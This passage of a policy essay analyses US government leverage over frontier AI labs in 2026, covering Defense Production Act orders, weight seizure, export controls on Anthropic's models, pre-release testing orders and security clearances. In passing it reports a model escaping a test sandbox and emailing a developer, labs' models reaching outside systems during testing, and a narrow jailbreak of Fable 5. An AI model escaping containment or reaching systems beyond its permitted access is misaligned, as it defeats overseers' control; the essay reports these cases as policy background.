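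Retraining also raises a free speech question that the earlier demands mostly avoid. If choosing what a model will and won't do is an editorial decision, an order to retrain would force Anthropic to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The government would probably find an order to retrain harder to defend than an order to drop contract terms, and it would have a stronger case if it asked for a separate military version and left the public model unchanged.

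### Handing over weights or compute

If the government had a copy of the weights and the right to modify them, it could retrain the model itself. It would need some skilled people, but removing refusals from a finished model takes far less work than training a new one.

The requisition power that lapsed in 1953 would have been the natural basis for such a demand. Without it, the government would have to describe the handover as a compelled sale under Title I. That description isn't absurd, because the Act defines "materials" broadly enough to include products and related technical information, and the lab would keep its own copy. But most frontier labs do not sell their weights, and the regulation lets a company refuse to supply what it makes only for itself. OpenAI might find this defence harder to use than other labs, because it has already put a working copy of o3 on a government supercomputer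 at Los Alamos. The company could answer that it licensed that copy for use and never sold the right to change it.

A president who took a model's weights without authority from Congress would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. The Defense Production Act's requisition power was still in force, but Truman had not used it. His lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

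Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case has become the standard guide to presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. A president who seized a lab's weights would have less statutory support than Truman, who had a requisition law he could have followed. Government lawyers could reply that Congress let the seizure power expire but never forbade seizures, which would put the action in Jackson's uncertain category. They might also cite a 1948 military draft law that lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders. That law covers goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, so it fits a general-purpose model poorly.

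Like *Youngstown*, the major questions doctrine weighs against reading the Defense Production Act's power to "allocate" as a power to order a company to hand over its model weights. The weights are most of what a lab owns, so a court would want clearer statutory language before allowing such an order.

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, and weights that a lab keeps secret would almost certainly qualify. If a law authorises the taking, the owner usually cannot block it by refusing payment. Without that authority, an offer to pay would not make the seizure lawful, so it would not save one that failed under *Youngstown*.

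Compensation would be hard to set. Courts look at what the owner lost, normally measured by market value, and ignore what the government gained. If the copy stayed on a classified network and the lab kept selling access, a court might find that the lab had lost little. If someone stole the government's copy, the loss could approach the value of the whole company.

The government could use the Act to direct compute more easily than model weights. The Act's definition of "facilities" covers buildings and the services that go with them, which fits data centres well. The government rationed scarce production in much the same way during the Korean War. To control the general distribution of a material such as AI chips in the civilian market, the president would first have to find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military cannot otherwise get enough without causing serious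 disruption. Those findings might not be difficult to make, since AI chips are already in short supply. The major questions doctrine would become a serious obstacle only if the president tried to redirect a large part of the industry's computing power.

Many labs rent their compute, so the government might not need to deal with the lab at all. A rated order to a cloud company could delay a training run, and the lab could not sue the cloud company for the delay. The lab might not get compensation from the government either. In October 1917 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire 1918 output of plate, and a customer called Omnia lost a profitable supply contract. The Supreme Court held that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. But in a later case, the government took all of a power canal's power, and the Court ordered compensation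 for a paper mill that had leased the right to draw water from the canal. A lab with a lease on particular machines would probably have a better claim than one with a contract for a certain number of computing hours.

### Why a threat may be enough

A lab would be unlikely to defy an order, given the criminal penalties. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which courts can sometimes do within days. Even so, the lab would face months of litigation with its largest potential customer while its investors and other customers watched.

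Suppose conceding would cost a lab 20, in whatever units it uses, and obeying an order that survived in court would cost it 60, because the order would go further than the deal on offer. The lab thinks the government has a 30% chance of winning. Fighting would cost another 10 in legal fees and lost business, so the expected cost of resisting is

$$0.3 \times 60 + 10 = 28.$$

The lab should concede even though it expects to win. Baker similarly writes that the mere availability of an authority can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result". Vague powers are especially useful as leverage because the target cannot rule out the worst case. Rozenshtein adds that other leading labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated.

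Anthropic refused anyway. It had described the two limits as part of its founding purpose, so its loss from conceding was presumably much greater than 20. Hegseth also had reasons not to carry out the threat. A court ruling against him might have narrowed Title I for later presidents as well. The supply-chain designation, by contrast, let him punish Anthropic without having to make it do any work.

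### What an order cannot get from the staff

Rated orders suit goods that an inspector can count and test. If the army orders 500 tanks by June, it can tell whether they have arrived and whether they drive. It could also test whether retraining had removed a model's refusals. But officials couldn't know whether researchers working on the next model had offered their best ideas.

The Act lets the government compel companies but, for the most part, not their employees. Title I's priority power expressly excludes contracts of employment, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, so the government could order Anthropic to do a job but could not order a particular engineer to stay and do it. During the iPhone dispute, The New York Times reported that some Apple engineers were discussing whether to refuse the work or resign if a court ordered it. Apple had estimated that the job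 would take six to ten people up to a month. A frontier training run requires far more people for much longer, and researchers who leave can find work elsewhere within days.

Even those who stayed could do the minimum. They might follow every instruction but not mention a better method, and nobody could prove they had withheld it. They would have even less reason to look for improvements than the mine manager in Hart's example, because they would neither gain from them nor have the satisfaction of having chosen the work. The Act could therefore give the government more of what a lab has already made, but it would be a poor way to get the next generation of models.

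### Renewal and reform

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950. They lapsed in October 2025, and Congress extended them that November in a government funding law, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). That extension was due to end on 30 September 2026.

Congress again renewed the Defense Production Act powers that Hegseth threatened to use in February, but only for ten weeks. The renewal clause, which appears in the Congressional Record (2026), moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 and changes nothing else. It was part of a stopgap spending law that passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that Trump signed the law in early September.

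A company would still be bound by any order it received before another lapse. Haynes Boone explained during the 2025 lapse that existing rated contracts continue and that the protection from customers' lawsuits is permanent. During a lapse, agencies cannot place new rated contracts, although they can arguably still issue orders under umbrella contracts that already carry a rating. A department that wanted to compel a lab would therefore have good reason to act before the deadline.

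A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would renew the powers for longer, to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, also offered it in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). As of August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

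Several changes would affect AI companies. The president could give priority to an order only if it were "necessary" for national defence, whereas the current Act allows "necessary or appropriate". The maximum fine for disobeying would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still trivial for a frontier lab, so the prison term would remain the main deterrent. The government could not use Title III to acquire 15% or more of a company's shares. A new subcommittee on emerging technology would study how AI and other fields affect national defence.

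The bill's most important change would require a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency, but it is unclear which powers this condition covers. The Congressional Research Service reads it as applying to any use of Title I. However, the bill puts it in a subsection about controlling the general distribution of materials in the civilian market, alongside a new one-year limit on such controls. If the condition covers only those controls, it would apply to the rationing of AI chips but not to an order addressed to one lab. Even the broader reading would restrain a president only a little, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are usually in force.

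Another clause would let agencies using Title I waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies. If AI counted as a critical technology, an agency might try to waive the rule that lets a company refuse to supply what it doesn't make. The bill's changes to Title I would not settle Baker's question of whether Congress meant to allow such orders at all.

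## Federal control over who may use new models

At the start of 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves when to release a model and who could use it. By the end of July, the Trump administration had made Anthropic withdraw two models, asked OpenAI to hold one back from the public, and was reportedly approving lists of customers. The administration took these steps without a new law from Congress. The Defense Production Act is mainly a way for the government to get what it needs for itself, whereas these steps restricted who else could have a model.

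### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. In late March, Fortune revealed that the company was developing a family of models called Mythos, and on 7 April Anthropic publicly described Claude Mythos Preview. About a week later, it decided not to release the model generally, as Forrest (2026) recounts in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*. Anthropic's reason was that the model was skilled at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that attackers exploit. The company said the model had found them in all operating systems and all browsers. When testers asked the model to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, it got out and emailed one of its developers to tell him.

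Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations, about 20 at first and later about 150. They included banks, software companies and communications companies, and together they controlled most of the critical infrastructure in the United States. The company called this Project Glasswing. It was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable.

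*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages. But Glasswing mattered far more to the companies involved, because a bank with Mythos could repair its software before a bank without it, and Anthropic alone chose which banks had it. This gave a private company a lot of influence over national security, which was a fairly good reason for officials to want a say in who got access.

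Agencies also wanted to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, and were asking for the company's help. The Pentagon had nevertheless designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and part of the government was removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it was working with the federal government on the danger that attackers would use Mythos against American infrastructure.

### Executive Order 14409

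In May, Trump postponed signing an executive order on frontier models because he had doubts about the policy, then signed a revised version less than two weeks later, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. An earlier draft would have given the government access to new models for 90 days before release. The final order cut this to 30 days, Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The essay *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* welcomes the change, arguing that 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

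The text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets out a procedure in four steps.

1. Officials develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
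2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Officials must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get early access so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

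The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have it before everyone else. Suppose a lab gives the government access on 1 September and the partners get the model on 1 October. If the partners need two months to repair their systems, the public will wait until December.

The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would presumably fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes other gaps. The order itself doesn't define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. The scheme could also miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part. The details companies did hand over would make federal systems a more attractive target for spies.

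Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, test their major models before and after release. The order added a secret threshold, a preview for the government before anyone else, and a federal role in choosing the early users. It also gave the leading role in testing to the NSA, which is part of the Department of War. That department had excluded Claude as a risk, and it would therefore decide whether Anthropic's next model was powerful enough for the preview. Three days later, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

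Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. An analysis in Just Security argues that he had little choice but to include this disclaimer, because a president cannot create such a requirement without a statute, and the order does not invoke one. But the disclaimer applies only to that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

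### The June export directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview. Partners got Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, which had similar abilities but extra safeguards. If a user asked Fable 5 for something dangerous, the system normally passed the request to an older, weaker model.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no practical way to check every user's nationality, so it turned both models off for all customers that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

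The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to Anthropic, officials gave it only verbal evidence of a single narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic conceded that no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak, and said it aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch misuse quickly. It also said that the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before the launch, that the testing took thousands of hours in all, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

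An unnamed senior official gave a different account to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official said Anthropic's response to the government's concerns was as much of a problem as the flaw and had damaged officials' trust in the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the warning apparently came from Amazon and calls the decision "entirely arbitrary".

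Anthropic's account serves the company's own interests, but it is on the record and specific enough for other experts to check. The official's complaint is harder to assess. Officials might reasonably worry that a company that plays down one jailbreak will be slow to deal with a worse one. That worry would justify demanding better procedures, which is roughly what Lutnick ended up with, but it hardly explains why he had to cut off every foreign user on a Friday evening.

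### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on export-control rules that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces. According to ifeng's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), which describes a copy of the letter that Bloomberg obtained, he cited a law on civilian technology that an adversary's military might use for intelligence. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, and the department would consider applications case by case. He did not explain why this was necessary, but he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the export-control statute, an individual can get up to 20 years in prison, far longer than under the Defense Production Act.

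Ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models, his Commerce Secretary told a company to apply for licences. The two documents rest on different powers, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a developer who read only the first would have been misled.

Part of the order depended on the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, an American company that shows controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule was meant for blueprints and source code, and it fits a chatbot awkwardly because a customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only answers, not the weights. Some of those answers might count as controlled technology, but they do not exist when the customer gets access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the bureau itself does not consider merely potential access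 a release. The rule fits Anthropic's foreign engineers better, since they may handle the weights.

The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items. But the category for model weights was part of a Biden administration rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

Anthropic might have won on this point in court, but the case would have been hard to bring. The export-control statute exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual law on challenging agencies, so the company would probably have had to show that Lutnick had exceeded his powers altogether or violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead.

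### The conditions for restoring access

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. In late June he told Anthropic that it had made "significant progress", according to Fortune (2026), and let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The models had been unavailable for 18 days.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments that Anthropic made in return, based on a letter seen by Reuters. The company agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. He also wrote on X that officials had worked to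 ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

The commitment on future models is probably the most important one, because it outlasts the dispute. Before June, Anthropic could decide alone how to release its next model. Now it has promised to work out the procedure with the government, and the phrase "if circumstances change" leaves the department free to decide when that promise is no longer enough. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the department acquired much of the residual right over access by giving up an order that a court might have struck down.

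The Commerce Department can stop Anthropic from supplying a model to foreigners, and in practice to everyone, but export law does not let it force the company to release a model or change how it trains the next one. Anthropic could withhold Mythos from the public in April without permission, and it still can.

The directive also had drawbacks for the government. Some European politicians called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and used it to argue that Europe needs its own AI. RUSI warns that other countries may turn to open-weight models, including Chinese ones, because nobody can revoke a model they have already downloaded. If many foreign customers leave, the next export order will affect fewer people abroad, and a larger share of the damage will fall on the American company.

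### GPT-5.6 and Gold Eagle

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 series only to organisations that the government had vetted. No public order required this, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". He had just seen Anthropic lose two models in an evening, so he had a good idea of what might happen if OpenAI refused.

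A similar question arose in July about Gold Eagle, an administration programme on access to the most capable cybersecurity models. The companies had drawn up their own lists of partners, and Anthropic had chosen who joined Glasswing. CNBC reported that these lists might now need White House approval. PCWPlus' *A Fehér Ház döntheti el, ki használhatja a legerősebb AI-modelleket*, a Hungarian account of the CNBC story, attributes the report to two unnamed people familiar with the matter and adds that the US government still describes participation as voluntary. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, writes more bluntly that the administration is "dictating" which companies get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

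Both descriptions could be accurate. A lab might be free to stay out of the programme but need approval for each partner once it joins. Or it might be formally free to ignore the White House's objections but expect a letter from Lutnick if it does. The June order says that developers and officials will "collaborate" in choosing partners, which differs from approval only when the two sides disagree. If Anthropic proposed 100 partners and the White House objected to ten, Anthropic could still supply those ten if it were only required to collaborate.

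OpenAI has said on the record that it let the government vet the first users of GPT-5.6, so what the two anonymous sources describe had already happened at least once. Their accounts alone are weak evidence that the government has a formal veto.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The administration finalised the framework that month but did not publish it.

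The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The day before, a group of AI policy advocates had asked Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework remained unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who is allowed to read it, and whether a participating company can still share its models with other governments.

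The last of these could soon have practical consequences. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its launch. If the framework gives the US government exclusive early access, British testers would have to wait, and a developer would lose their help in the weeks when problems are easiest to fix.

Trump's order openly provided for a classified test, but it described the framework, whose rules are unpublished, only as "voluntary". The administration may have a good reason for withholding all of it, but outsiders cannot tell whether the framework keeps the order's promise not to create a licensing requirement.

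### The September accord

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. Anthropic reported four cases. On 29 September, Trump brought technology executives to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on safety. The same day he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), so the document is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

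The text runs to one page, plus a page of signatures. It provides for four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that trains or deploys frontier models should

- monitor their capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from breaking into other systems
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds
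- hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check the same controls
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

The accord covers more kinds of danger than the June order, and it applies while a model is still in training. But each company hires its own auditor and appoints its own committee, and the government does none of the checking. The accord doesn't require a company to cancel a release at any level of risk. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open whether the measures will later become law.

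Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation. Dario Amodei signed it for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

In June the administration recalled a model three days after its launch, yet in September, oddly, it trusted companies to police themselves. Officials may care mostly about who gets cyber capabilities and be content to leave the rest of AI safety to the companies. Or different people may be making the decisions. Trump has resisted new safety rules throughout, whereas Lutnick's letter dealt with a single company that the administration already distrusted.

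### The Super Intelligence Force

A few days later, in early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that he said would "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its 120-day timetable runs to about the beginning of February 2027 if the count starts with the announcement.

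Who leads the group may matter more than its stated purpose. Commerce and the NSA have each been controlling access to new models in their own way, and neither can overrule the other. A group that includes the vice president could settle disputes between them. But its leader is an intelligence chief who is used to working in secret, and his appointment makes it less likely that the rules will be published soon.

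Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic over its contract, has also threatened export controls. Lutnick's department runs those controls, but since June a lab has to take the threat seriously no matter which official makes it.

### How voluntary is it?

The administration's measures differ a good deal in how firmly the public record supports them and in what happens to a company that refuses.

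| Measure | Best evidence for its terms | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Published text | None in the order |
| June directive | Lutnick's letter, as reported by journalists who saw it, and Anthropic's statement | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's public statements | Not known |
| Approval of partner lists | Two unnamed sources | Officials say taking part is voluntary |
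| August framework | Press reports, since the text is unpublished | Officially none |
| September accord | Published text | No legal penalty |

Only the June directive was formally compulsory, but critics argue that the whole arrangement amounts to licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* said much the same of the June order before Lutnick had acted.

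They are mostly right about the largest labs. A company that releases a powerful model without a federal preview now knows that the government can take it off the market within hours, and that getting it back may take weeks of negotiation. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the June directive showed that the government could easily take a decision back from a company, since Lutnick needed only a letter and did not have to defend it before a judge.

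The term "de facto licensing" is an exaggeration in one respect, because taking part in government testing, unlike holding a licence, does not guarantee a lab permission to release its model. Anthropic had worked with the US government on testing Fable 5 for weeks before the launch and still had to withdraw it. Labs therefore bear most of the burdens of a licensing system without the main benefit of knowing that they may go ahead.

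### Speed and secrecy

Officials have a serious case for acting quickly. If a model can find flaws in every major operating system, attackers could do a lot of damage in the months Congress would need to pass a law, or even in the weeks a court would need to hear arguments. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Foreign intelligence services would like to use such models, and a company about to launch a product has a reason to play down the danger.

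There are also reasons for secrecy. If the NSA published its test, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which kinds of attack American officials most fear. Announcing a jailbreak before the company has fixed it would also help people use it.

These arguments do not justify everything the administration has done. The government can act quickly in an emergency and still let the company respond afterwards, as under the supply-chain act of 2018. It could also keep the contents of the test secret while publishing who makes the decision, how long they have, what reasons they must give the company and who hears an appeal.

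RUSI contrasts the American arrangement with the European Union's AI Act, under which regulators can also demand access to a model and bring in outside experts to evaluate it. The Act's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for evaluators without defining it, and labs are reluctant to open their models to an office that can also punish them. Still, the statute sets out the regulators' powers, so a European developer at least knows what they may ask for.

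Keeping a threshold secret may also make it worse. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that any trigger, whether a published amount of compute or a classified capability score, should only decide which models get a closer look. Further training can make a model much more dangerous after it has passed, and the risk also depends on how the company releases it. Outside researchers could point out such weaknesses if they could see the framework. The labs concede that many pre-release tests are rough proxies for what a model can do in real use.

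### Appeals and smaller firms

Trump's order gives a company no way to contest the NSA's decision that its model is covered, and it expressly creates no rights enforceable in court. A customer or would-be partner that the government rejects has even less recourse, as it may never learn that officials considered it. A security company with Mythos 5 can sell better protection than one without it, so whoever approves the list also decides which companies get that commercial advantage, without having to give a reason.

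RUSI's main worry is that each lab has to bargain with the government alone. Without a common standard, officials can be strict with a company they dislike and lenient with one they favour, and outsiders cannot tell when this happens. It is unclear whether it happened this summer. The government gave Anthropic a legal order and OpenAI a request, which may reflect favouritism or the fact that Anthropic had already released its model and OpenAI had not.

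Smaller labs complained in August about the private rulebook, according to Nolan. Some of them may be largely unaffected, since a test based on capability should exempt weaker models. But the process could be very expensive for a small company close to the threshold. Suppose a start-up spends $10 million a month and has one product. A 30-day preview followed by two months with trusted partners would cost it $30 million before it earned anything from the public, while OpenAI could keep selling its previous model. The start-up also couldn't plan for this, because it wouldn't know where the threshold was until officials told it.

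Developers of open-weight models, whatever their size, have a further problem because staged access assumes that the developer runs the model on its own servers and can add or remove users. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't limit them to trusted partners, and Lutnick could not have recalled them with a letter. The government can control access to these models only before release, so officials will be tempted to review them for longer and to refuse more often. Yet foreign developers can publish comparable models without U.S. approval, which makes a long delay harder to justify.

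Since the directive, Anthropic has said that it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts. Congress could draw on proposals such as the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers security testing of frontier models. A law of this kind would give officials firmer powers than the export rules do, but an administration that can already get what it wants by sending a letter has little reason to ask for one, because the law would also require officials to publish their procedure and perhaps defend their decisions in court.

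## Security clearances and classified work inside AI companies

The June export directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models for 18 days. Classified work routinely excludes foreign employees, usually permanently. A company that wants to do classified work has to let the government vet its managers, inspect its premises and, if it has foreign owners, change the makeup of its board. No law requires a lab to seek a clearance, but a lab without one must rely on other companies to run its models on classified networks.

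### How clearances work

The rules for contractors doing classified work are in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available in full online at the eCFR. Five federal bodies can grant clearances to contractors, and the Pentagon's security agency handles most cases.

A facility clearance is a government decision that a company may have access to classified information. A federal agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company for work that requires the information; the company can't apply on its own. The company must be organised and located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. It needs separate approval to store classified information on its own premises.

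The senior manager, the security officer and the person who runs the insider-threat programme must hold personal clearances at the same level as the company's own. They must normally be US citizens. The government also lists anyone else who can influence the company's management, such as directors and majority shareholders. It may require them to get clearances or let the board exclude them from access to classified information. To exclude a director, the board certifies that he will see nothing classified and cannot "adversely affect" the company's performance of classified contracts.

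Employees get personal clearances only if their work requires them, and the company may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. The government investigates each candidate and decides whether to grant the clearance. A cleared employee must still sign a non-disclosure agreement and may see only the classified information her task requires. Foreign nationals can get limited access in rare cases, when a contract urgently needs their unusual skills, but never to top secret material, intelligence or nuclear weapons data.

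If the government invalidates a company's clearance, the company can't win new classified contracts but may finish existing ones if the customer agrees. If it revokes the clearance, the company must return or dispose of all its classified material. If it suspends an individual's clearance, the employer must immediately cut off that person's access to classified information.

Courts rarely help people who lose clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court left the merits of such decisions almost entirely to the executive. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Krebs resigned within days. An AI lab that does a lot of classified work would be open to the same kind of pressure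 over whom it employs.

### Foreign owners and proxy boards

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has enough power over its management to expose secrets or disrupt classified work. Officials look at debts, contracts and foreign income as well as shares, and they can require a company to change or end a loan agreement. Leading labs borrow heavily, and several have taken money from Gulf state funds, so these rules could affect how they pay for their next models.

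The remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has.

| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | What the investor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, but no right to a board seat | A board resolution, certified every year, that the investor will have no access to secrets | Its shares and votes |
| A right to a board seat, but no control | A security control agreement, with at least one cleared American as an outside director | Its seat |
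| Effective ownership or control | A special security agreement | A minority of the board and a direct voice in the business |
| Effective ownership or control, where officials want the owner fully insulated | A proxy agreement or voting trust | The profits and, often, a veto over a few large transactions |

The US arm of the British defence group BAE Systems works under a special security agreement. A company under such an agreement can usually see top secret material only if the government finds that access serves the national interest. A proxy agreement doesn't restrict the company's access, but the foreign owner gives up much more control.

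The owner keeps its shares under a proxy agreement, but American citizens approved by the government cast its votes. These proxy holders must have clearances and no previous ties to the company or the owner, and they all join the board. They can replace the chief executive, set the budget or bid for a contract without asking the owner. The agreement may still require the owner's consent to sell or mortgage the main assets, merge, dissolve the company or file for bankruptcy. A voting trust works much the same way, except that the trustees also take legal title to the shares.

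A proxy agreement transfers most of the owner's residual control to proxy holders whom the government approves. At a frontier lab, the proxy holders would probably depend on the managers to explain each proposed training run, which would give the managers much of the real authority. The owner's remaining veto could also matter more than it does at an ordinary defence company, because a lab that had to mortgage its data centres to pay for its next model would need the owner's consent.

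The Pentagon may soon review contractors' foreign ownership well beyond classified work. Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense Contractors Must Disclose Thy Owner* describes a change that would make such a review a possible condition for winning and keeping other defence contracts. Small companies and commercial suppliers that have never been reviewed could then be included.

### An example

Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, 600 of whom are foreign nationals. A foreign state's investment fund owns 12% of the lab and appoints one of its seven directors. The chief executive is American and the chief scientist is French. An intelligence agency wants the lab to train a version of its model on top secret documents, and sponsors the lab for a clearance.

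The chief executive and the two security officials get personal clearances. Because the fund has a board seat but does not control the lab, the lab signs a security control agreement and appoints an American outside director. The fund's director can still vote on the budget and the next training run, but he does not sit on the committee of cleared directors that oversees security for the classified work.

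The chief scientist is a harder case because he is a foreigner and can't get a top secret clearance. The board would have to certify that he cannot adversely affect the classified contract, which is difficult because he decides how the company trains its models. The lab could instead move the classified work to a subsidiary with its own managers and ask officials for permission to exclude the parent company from access to that work. He would then train the general model, and the subsidiary would adapt a copy that he could not see.

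The 600 foreign employees could still enter the ordinary offices. The lab would have to separate the classified rooms and control entry with badges and escorts. Foreign staff could also keep working on the original weights, which are not classified. The adapted weights might reveal parts of the documents used to train them, so only cleared employees could handle those weights. If the adapted model started giving bad answers, the French scientist might be the most likely to know why, but he couldn't look at the prompts.

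If the fund later bought 60% of the lab, the government would probably insist on a proxy agreement. The fund would then lose its say over the general model as well, apart from any veto over large transactions.

The deemed export rule can restrict foreign staff even at a lab with no classified work. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether before the industry objected. The article proposes vetting employees according to their access instead. In an example with 600 staff, perhaps 500 would need only basic checks. Another 80, who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous weapons knowledge, would need a review of their foreign contacts. The 20 who could copy the weights or disable safeguards would get the strictest checks.

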